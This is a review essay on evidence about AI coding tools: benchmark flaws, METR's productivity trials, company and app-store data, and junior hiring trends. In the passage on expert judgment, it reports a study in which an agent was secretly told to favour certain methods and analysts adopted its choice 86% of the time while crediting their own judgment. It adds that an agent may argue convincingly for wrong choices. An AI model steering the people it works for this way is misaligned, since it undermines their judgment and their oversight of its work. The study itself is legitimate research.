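These percentages are reliable only if the benchmark tasks are sound. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found many faulty tasks in both. Both benchmarks draw on past fixes from real projects. A test written for one fix may reject another correct fix because it uses a different function name or error message. The test may also accept an incorrect fix whose errors it doesn't cover.

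The source of the tests seems to matter a great deal. Peng, Lyu and colleagues cite an audit in which an AI judge disagreed with 32.4% of the verdicts from tests inherited from a project's own changes, but with only 1.4% of those from tests people wrote for the benchmark. METR's maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 bugs and would have accepted a patch for only one of those bugs. In those three projects, then, the tests were much more likely to be too lenient than too strict.

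Tests that reject correct work can explain only a little of the lowest scores. If a tenth of LoLBench's tasks were impossible to pass, Opus 5's score would rise from 14% to about 16% on the rest. Four fifths of the tasks would have to be faulty for its true success rate to be 70%. Faulty tests matter more for high scores, because a model that has solved every solvable task can seem to have stopped improving.

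High scores can also mislead because the models may have seen the answers in training. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites studies which found that a substantial share of SWE-bench successes came from weak tests or leaked training data. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes an attempt to avoid such leakage by using companies' private code and public code whose licences might discourage AI companies from training on it. Using the public code only helps if AI companies leave it out of their training data.

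RoadmapBench and LoLBench also use public projects, so the finished upgrades could be in the models' training data. If memorization helped, the models are worse at carrying out new upgrades than their scores suggest.

Even a flawless benchmark wouldn't measure what share of ordinary maintenance AI can do, because its developers don't pick tasks at random. Xu and colleagues kept only tasks on which stronger and weaker models got different scores, and Desai and colleagues chose theirs partly for difficulty. A typical upgrade could be easier than the ones in RoadmapBench. Comparisons within a benchmark are safer. For example, ChainSWE's results of 58.9% and 36.5% come from the same bugs, and the only difference between the two tests was whose earlier fixes the agent had to build on.

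## Do AI tools speed up experienced programmers? METR's two trials

Benchmarks such as ChainSWE test agents working without human help. To find out whether AI helps programmers, researchers have to time people working with and without it, preferably on their ordinary work. METR has run two such trials. In the first, in early 2025, AI slowed experienced programmers down. In the second, which began in August 2025, AI probably sped them up, but so many programmers were unwilling to work without it that METR doesn't trust the figures.

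### The first trial, February to June 2025

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helps. One reported a 56% speed-up, but the task was to write a very basic web server, which is unlike most programming and probably common in the models' training data. Another trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), it found an average gain of 26%, concentrated among junior developers. That trial counted the code changes developers submitted, and that number can rise without more work getting done if they split their changes into smaller pieces.

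Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before anyone knew whether AI would be available. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had five years of experience with their project, which had over a million lines of code. One of them, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. The trial worked as follows:

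1. Each developer listed real bugs and feature requests to work on, and split up any job that would take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided, task by task, whether to allow AI.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, submitted it to the project's normal review and made any changes the reviewer wanted.
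5. The developer reported the time spent before and after the review.

Developers earned $150 an hour. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The measure of AI's effect was

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a value of −50% would mean that AI halves the time. The raw value was +34%. But the coin had happened to assign slightly harder tasks to the AI group, judging by the developers' forecasts, and correcting for this brought the figure down to +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. In other words, the 136 tasks with AI took about a fifth longer than the 110 without it would lead one to expect.

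The lower end of that interval is close to zero, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down isn't overwhelming. The evidence against a large speed-up is much stronger, and a large speed-up is what nearly everyone had predicted:

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The developers, before the work | −24% |
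| The developers, after the work | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about whether AI would help, and doing the work with it hardly changed their minds.

### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues labelled what the developers were doing in the screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible. Waiting took only 4% of the time, and checking and cleaning up the output took 9%.

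Becker and colleagues considered 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some support for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they were most familiar with.
- The projects were large and complex, and the developers reported that AI does worse in such projects.
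- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

Becker and colleagues found evidence against six other explanations. For example, developers who used similar editors with and without AI took 24% longer with AI, so unfamiliar software probably didn't cause the slowdown. The evidence on the remaining nine explanations was mixed or missing. With only 16 developers, comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence, and they call this part of their analysis speculative.

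Lower effort, one of the unresolved explanations, may also account for the gap between felt and measured speed. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, but this is a guess. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Davison asked Nate Rush about the gap, and Rush replied that the study didn't fully address it.

The trial is weak evidence about programmers in general, because people who have spent five years on a project have less to gain from AI than almost anyone else. Becker and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

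METR also had early results from agents working alone on several of the same projects. The agents, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could often get the core of a change right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. On this kind of work in early 2025, a programmer without AI was usually the fastest way to get an acceptable change, because programmers using AI took longer and agents alone didn't finish the work.

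In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant who works on the discussion site LessWrong writes that models had become strikingly more capable since his part of the trial in February. He wasn't sure he had used agents at the start.

### The second trial, from August 2025

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial with newer tools. In it, 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. As before, the developers chose their own tasks and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI. This time the developers were paid $50 an hour.

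The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and the newly recruited developers took 4% less (interval −15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so neither result is clear evidence of a speed-up. Some people have nevertheless reported that METR found an 18% productivity gain, and *METR’s developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects that claim.

The change between the trials is more informative than either figure alone. If AI's true effect had stayed the same and the two estimates were independent, a swing from +19% to −18% would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because six of the original 16 developers didn't return for the second trial, and AI may have affected them differently. Still, the change is consistent with METR's view, based partly on conversations with participants, that AI was probably helping developers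 more by early 2026 than a year before.

### How withheld tasks bias the result

The main problem was that developers had come to rely on AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

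A hypothetical example shows how this distorts the result. A developer has ten tasks that would each take her two hours without AI. AI barely helps with six of them and cuts the other four to half an hour each.

| Invented tasks | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that AI barely helps with | 12 hours | 11.4 hours | 5% |
| Four that suit AI | 8 hours | 2 hours | 75% |
| All ten | 20 hours | 13.4 hours | 33% |

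If AI would save a developer a third of her time, but she keeps the four tasks that suit AI out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of only 5%. Flipping a coin to decide which tasks allow AI doesn't fix this, because it only randomizes the tasks she submits. The trial will also underestimate the average saving across all developers if those who gain most from AI don't take part.

Lower pay probably made both problems worse, since people are less likely to accept working more slowly for $50 an hour than for $150. But METR thinks the main cause was higher expectations of AI.

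METR says that only a minority of developers and tasks were affected, which limits the bias. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, roughly estimated its size from METR's published data. Across the whole sample, AI cut the time tasks took by 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. When TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, the overall saving rose to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

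Even so, 20% could be too low, because the tasks developers withheld may have been unlike any they submitted. One developer expected AI to cut a task from 20 hours to two, a saving of 90%. If such tasks made up a tenth of the work, measured by how long it would take without AI, and AI saved 6% on everything else, the overall saving would be 14%. If they made up a third, it would be 34%. But developers have been poor at predicting how much time AI will save them. On tasks where they expected to save an hour or more, the saving was only seven percentage points greater than on the others.

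### Other problems with the second trial

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers give up on the tasks that take longest without AI, the comparison leaves out those hours and AI looks less useful than it is.

Agents also make it hard to measure how long a task takes. If a developer gives an agent a bug to fix, works on something else for 40 minutes, and then spends five minutes checking the fix, the bug took five minutes of her attention but 45 minutes overall. Some developers told METR they had trouble reporting their time in such cases. The more agents someone runs at once, the less meaningful "time per task" becomes.

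The work could differ too. Some developers wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, or noticed a difference in code quality. Some chose different kinds of tasks now that they had agents, so some of the time saved was on work they wouldn't otherwise have done. The developers also reported only their own time, not their code reviewers' time, which matters because Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that reviews take longer after companies adopt agents.

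The trial may also be biased in AI's favour, because developers who are out of practice at programming by hand may do it more slowly than they did in 2024. One developer compared going back to working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. In that case, the trial would correctly measure how much developers now depend on AI, but exaggerate how much faster they are than before they had it.

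### Surveys, transcripts and a new kind of trial

METR listed several alternatives to its old design, including shorter, better-paid experiments. Another was to have each person use AI for all of their tasks or none, but then even more people would refuse to take part. In 2026 it published results from three other approaches: a survey, an analysis of its own staff's work with agents, and an experiment in which everyone does the same task.

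For the survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. The answers can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken many hours by hand but wasn't worth that much time. The median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to the investors' site Angels Den. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to. Staff polls at Anthropic put the self-reported speedup even higher, at up to 12 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though METR considered those polls very weak evidence.

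METR (2026) used records of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions from January 2026, rather than their own sense of how fast they worked, to estimate how long the same tasks would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, and running more agents at once may have increased them. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower.

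One reason is that people don't use agents for everything. If AI makes a share f of someone's work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/k)

A tenfold speed-up on half of the work makes the whole job 1.8 times as fast. That estimate is too high if some of the work resembles the dashboard.

The fixed-task experiment is the closest of the three to a replacement for the old trials, and it used models from 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

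This design solves the worst problems of the second trial. Nobody has to give up AI, so people have less reason to refuse to take part, and nobody can hold back a task. Counting only active time also makes it easier to deal with agents that run in the background. However, the figure of 1.8 compares two AI models and doesn't measure how much either helps compared with having no AI. It also comes from a single task on which progress is easy to check by timing the script, so the newer model's advantage could be much smaller on work that takes more judgment. METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its papers.

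### Programmer, agent or both

These speed-ups don't show that a programmer with AI does better than AI alone. To measure what the programmer contributes, researchers would have to add a third group in which the agent works alone. The studies below that compare people and agents each cover only part of this comparison.

METR has compared how people and AI agents working alone perform on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the measure METR used, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only when the budget is smaller than this.

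METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, to make the training 1% faster. It then let six models work on the problem, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would make it about 4% faster. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

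People therefore still did better on all but small budgets. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, since it rests on interviews with two contributors and a model's guesses. The contest is also a hard test for agents, because volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. Greenblatt's agents made little progress on a similarly well-optimised problem. But if agents are cheaper for the first small gains and people for later ones, a team that divided the work that way might do better than either alone.

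AI agents working alone also fall short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. An employee who can meet that standard without help should still meet it with an agent, unless using the agent makes the work worse, so on those tasks a person with AI probably beats AI alone. The person's advantage would come from knowing which work to give the agent and what to correct. At OpenAI, for instance, agents succeed at 79% of jobs that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs finished models.

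People can only correct an agent if they disagree with it, and they may disagree less often than they think. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 61 experienced analysts a data analysis task. Fifty used Claude Code, and 11 chose to work without an agent. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers randomly picked one of two reasonable options and secretly told the agent to favour it.

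The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without its influence, they would have chosen that option about 50% of the time, so the agent in effect settled roughly 72% of the decisions. When it argued against a preference an analyst had already stated, the analyst switched 60% of the time. Yet about half of those who answered a questionnaire afterwards thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's.

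The 50 analysts with an agent took a median of 65 minutes, and 3 of them made a serious error in their method. The 11 without one took a median of 90 minutes, and 6 made a serious error. The people who chose to work without an agent had less experience, so these differences don't show that the agent helped. Both options were reasonable and the agent had instructions not to misrepresent the data, so the 86% doesn't show that the analysts were careless. A programmer reviewing an agent's code has a harder job, because some of the agent's choices will be wrong and it may generate equally convincing arguments for those.

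## More code, and how much more software: evidence from companies and the job market

METR's trials timed people on individual tasks. Finishing tasks faster doesn't necessarily mean a company ships more software or needs fewer programmers. By 2026 researchers could check both using company records, app-store data and payrolls.

### A company that asked for twice as much

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company officially measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it adds the change to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using 196,212 pull requests and the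 usage logs of two coding tools.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two stricter methods gave estimates of only 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods wrongly attribute much of the surge in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI, but they are more confident that AI helped than about how much.

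The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers apparently didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Larger pull requests don't prove that developers did more work, though, since AI often writes longer code than necessary. Bug fixes rose faster than new features, and it was unclear how many of them repaired faults that AI had introduced. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the 12% gain in older ones was not statistically significant. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also used old and complex projects.

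Reviewers couldn't keep up. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company turned to automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

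Nearly a third of the changes therefore had no human review, and people approved many of the others without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. But such measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to modify in two years. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-source projects. Most pull requests that people wrote with AI got no explicit review before maintainers closed them, and contributors with little stake in the code got less scrutiny than core members.

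He and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the conditions were favourable. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, had many new repositories and pushed hard for adoption. Spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

A merged change still needs more work before it becomes a product that somebody uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains beyond merged changes, using the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and Microsoft's records of which AI tools they used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because a match from the same year might have been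 using AI privately.

They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended. Developers who had adopted all three produced the following, as a multiple of what they would have produced without them:

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
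| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

So coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180% and releases by 30%. People may adopt a new tool just as they begin a busy period, which would inflate all these numbers. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on tools without AI. The bottom row could also be too low, because a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one. A team that releases on a fixed schedule could therefore deliver much more without increasing its number of releases.

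Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps released had risen since mid-2025, most sharply on Apple's and Chrome's stores. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not increased on any of the four. A growing share of new apps found hardly any users. Either the additional apps aren't very good or people take time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, such as a scheduling tool that saves a dental practice an hour a day.

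### Amdahl's law

The formula from the previous section for speeding up part of someone's work, 1 / (1 − f + f/k), is Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl used it to show why adding processors speeds up a program less than one might hope. If coding is 30% of a programmer's work and AI makes it five times as fast, the whole job becomes 1.32 times as fast. If coding becomes instantaneous, the whole job becomes only 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70% takes as long as before.

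The actual share of time that developers spend coding is uncertain. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) quotes a 2019 paper that reviewed existing studies and found shares between 9% and 61%. Instantaneous coding would make the whole job 1.1 times as fast at 9% and 2.6 times as fast at 61%. Amdahl's law therefore implies a ceiling on the speedup, but these studies don't establish whether it is low or high.

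The ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks, because each one increases f. To get 2.09 times the output purely by speeding up coding, the developers at He and colleagues' company would have had to spend at least 52% of their time on it. They may have spent less, because AI was also doing much of the reviewing. But a large amount of new code also creates work, which lowers the ceiling. If coding took no time but checking the results added a tenth of the original working day, the overall speed-up would be 1.25 instead of 1.43.

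Demirer and colleagues have a more general model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights is

Y = (½C^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code, H is the human effort that goes into turning it into a product, and Y is the finished software, all starting at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Infinite code raises it by only 26%, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first doubling. But Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from tools that left most of the later stages to people. Better agents could take over some of that human effort, and the limit would then rise.

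### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the limit will hold. They divide software work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a result that somebody has verified and will answer for. All three require a deep understanding of the code and the business. In their view, AI has already removed most of the work from execution, so even a perfect coding model would change little from now on. They argue that the other two parts have resisted automation for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities.

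American job statistics fit this account quite well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "computer programmers", who mainly write code to other people's specifications, separately from "software developers", who design systems and take charge of projects. It expects the number of programmers to fall by 7% between 2025 and 2035, partly because of automation, and the number of developers to grow by 10%.

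Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep a role in both deciding and delivering, even though agents may learn to do both. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, they say, every competitor can use it to decide equally well, so the decision stops being an advantage and human judgment moves to harder ones. They expect harder decisions to keep arising because software keeps getting more complex. For delivery, they argue that society can use norms, liability law and regulation to keep people accountable even if the technical barriers disappear. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

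The answer about decisions is the weaker of the two. An endless supply of hard decisions doesn't guarantee that people will be better than AI at making them. If AI were better at every level, a company would gain nothing by moving its staff up a level. METR found that current models are far from that when it had them design evaluations. But the models' limits there look like limits of ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that ability is the limit. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan himself has described a future in which chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI. If that paraphrase is fair, AI could replace people even in top-level decisions.

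The answer about accountability is stronger, but it doesn't establish how many people companies will need. One person can be accountable for work that would otherwise take many people, as Jarred Sumner was for the port of Bun while directing up to 64 agents at once. At He and colleagues' company, people had stopped checking nearly a third of the changes within a year of the mandate, and no law or norm prevented it.

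Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this is a bad idea, and there is some evidence for that. They cite SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent sessions that open-source developers volunteered to share. Code that people accepted without supervising the agent introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of code written by humans alone. Developers who volunteer may not be typical. Still, the finding is a reason for companies to keep employing people who can check the code, at least until agents get much better at security.

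### Were the layoffs at Block, Snap and Intuit about AI?

If AI were already replacing programmers, layoffs would seem the natural place to look. Narayanan and Kapoor examined three that made headlines in 2026:

- Block, which makes Cash App, cut 4,000 jobs in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI allowed smaller teams. But Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under financial pressure, and a data scientist who quit reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.
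- Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April, and its chief executive mainly cited AI. An activist investor had been demanding savings. The cuts included 150 jobs of various kinds in the augmented-reality division, whereas AI would be more likely to eliminate programming jobs across the whole company.
- Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May and announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press connected the two, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company wanted fewer managers and coordinators.

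They conclude that AI wasn't the real reason for any of these layoffs. Intuit never claimed it was. Block and Snap did cite AI, and although financial pressure explains why they wanted to cut jobs, AI could still have influenced how many people they thought they could lose.

Official filings support Narayanan and Kapoor. New York State requires companies to report mass layoffs and asks whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. Companies may prefer not to admit this on a government form, just as they may like to boast about AI to investors. In public announcements, employers blame AI far more often. International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) reports a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for 121,401 planned job cuts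 across all industries from January to October, a fifth of the total. The monthly number fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October. Replacement by AI is unlikely to have fallen by 97% in five months while the models kept improving, so the count probably reflects which explanations employers favored at the time.

### Young workers, AI and remote work

Companies can shrink a profession without firing anyone, by hiring less. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could take on. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations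 was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. The gap came from reduced hiring, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. When they compare only the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, the gap for young workers is 17.9 percentage points. Controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who went to college reduces it to 9.1, and adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0, which is no longer statistically significant. Education may be a rival explanation, or it may be part of how AI affects employment, since models are particularly good at what people learn from textbooks.

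Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work for the fall in junior hiring. They argue that working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and makes it harder for them to learn from colleagues, so hiring them becomes less worthwhile. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries from 2017 to 2025. AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predicted a similar fall in the junior share of hires when tested separately, but when the two were tested together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI mostly disappeared. The timing supports their explanation, because the junior share was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. The economist Joshua Mask likewise found a pay penalty for new workers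 in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent one in jobs exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work alone, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the gap shrank only from 17.9 points to 15.2. The studies measure different things, since one counts young people in work and the other the junior share of new hires. The payroll data extend to mid-2026, when the gap was still widening, long after the pandemic had sent people home. Remote work probably explains much of the early decline in junior hiring, and AI may explain more of what has happened since. The two causes are especially hard to separate for programmers because software development is near the top of both rankings.

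The figures for software developers are mixed. AEI's *AI is having job effects and that's OK* reports that, in the same payroll data, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak, though some later reports date the fall from 2024. For the occupation as a whole, *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) found that employment growth had slowed sharply since the release of ChatGPT, and that a slowdown in the industries that employ coders didn't account for it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the shortfall in growth at about 3 percentage points a year, but the number of jobs was still growing.

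Demand for developers has been recovering since 2025. The job site Indeed's index of developer vacancies stood at 78.1 in October 2026, up 28% from its low in May 2025 but only a third of its 2022 peak. Jobs for experienced people accounted for 71% of the growth in vacancies in the year to May 2026, according to Expansión's *Hay más empleos para programadores, pero la IA complica el camino* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts that the number of developers will grow by 10%, from 1.72 million to 1.89 million, by 2035. Its previous forecast, reported in April by Meyersohn (2026) in *The demise of software engineering jobs has been greatly exaggerated*, was 15% growth by 2034.

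### Why jobs don't track what AI can do

It is tempting to treat these job figures as a verdict on whether programmers are still better than AI. They aren't, because employment also depends on how much software people want. Suppose AI lets each programmer produce twice as much and the price of software halves. Employment then changes by a factor of

2^(ε − 1)

where ε, the price elasticity of demand, measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If ε is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much software and the number of programmers rises by 41%. If ε is 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much and the number falls by 29%. The AI is the same in both cases, and in both it still needs a programmer.

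TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that demand for software has been elastic enough for better tools to create more jobs. Its director, James Bessen, told Meyersohn that the same thing happened with textiles. Automation made cloth cheap in the 19th century, consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment in the industry grew until roughly the 1960s, even though machines had long been better than people at weaving. But employment eventually fell, and Demirer and colleagues found that new apps weren't attracting more use, which suggests that demand for consumer software may already be less elastic than TPRI hopes. Demand from businesses could be much stronger.

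Jobs can also remain after people lose their advantage over AI, because the law requires a responsible person, customers insist on one, or companies are slow to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor add that firing people is expensive and loses knowledge that nobody wrote down, so a company that needs fewer programmers may wait for some to leave.

Jobs can also disappear before AI can do them. In a survey of over 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made them because of AI they had put to use. Some companies cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm compiles the layoff counts, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI.

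For programmers, the fall in junior hiring could matter more than the total number of jobs. Companies now want experienced developers to supervise agents, and those developers learned the work in junior positions. If companies keep hiring fewer beginners, in ten years they will have fewer people who can check agents' work, whether or not it still needs checking.

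## How long human–machine teams stayed ahead in chess

Coding agents are too new to show whether their work will still need human checking in ten years, but chess has a longer record. After an engine (a chess-playing program) beat the world champion, teams of a person and an engine kept beating engines alone for years. That lead eventually disappeared, though people often cite it as a sign that programmers with AI will stay ahead of AI alone.

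### From Deep Blue to freestyle

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In June 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first "advanced chess" match. Both players could consult chess programs and a database of past games, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. The match didn't test whether a team was stronger than an engine, because both sides were teams. Unaided players could still draw matches against engines, and did so three times in 2002 and 2003. Desktop programs then won decisively in 2005 and again in 2006, when they beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik.

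Freestyle tournaments were a better test because people could enter with any mixture of human and computer help. According to the blog post *Centaurs of vibe coding*, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first big one in 2005, finishing ahead of grandmasters with computers. Kasparov thought they won because they were the best at coaching their machines on what to examine.

Seven more freestyle events followed by 2008. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, recalls that teams came out ahead in these events, although engines drew many games. Ken Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a 2013 engine to compare the quality of moves in 850 freestyle performances and about as many by engines alone from the same years. Freestyle players filled 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the 2013 engine's preferred move, but their average error was slightly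 larger than that of the engines playing alone. Some of those engines had more thinking time, which may partly explain their smaller errors, but even at its height the teams' lead depended on how it was measured.

Nickel also reports on a tournament in 2014, in which 30 entrants could choose before each round whether to play as a team or leave everything to an engine. After 18 of 29 rounds, teams had won 24 games against lone engines, lost 13 and drawn 59. Their share of the points, p, was 55.7%. On the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, that is a lead of

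400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = 40 points

The lead may not have been real. If the two sides had been equally strong, the decisive games would still have split at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. Teams also played White more often, and averaging their scores as White and as Black cuts the lead to about 30 points. A private engine on unusually powerful hardware had tied the teams 15–15.

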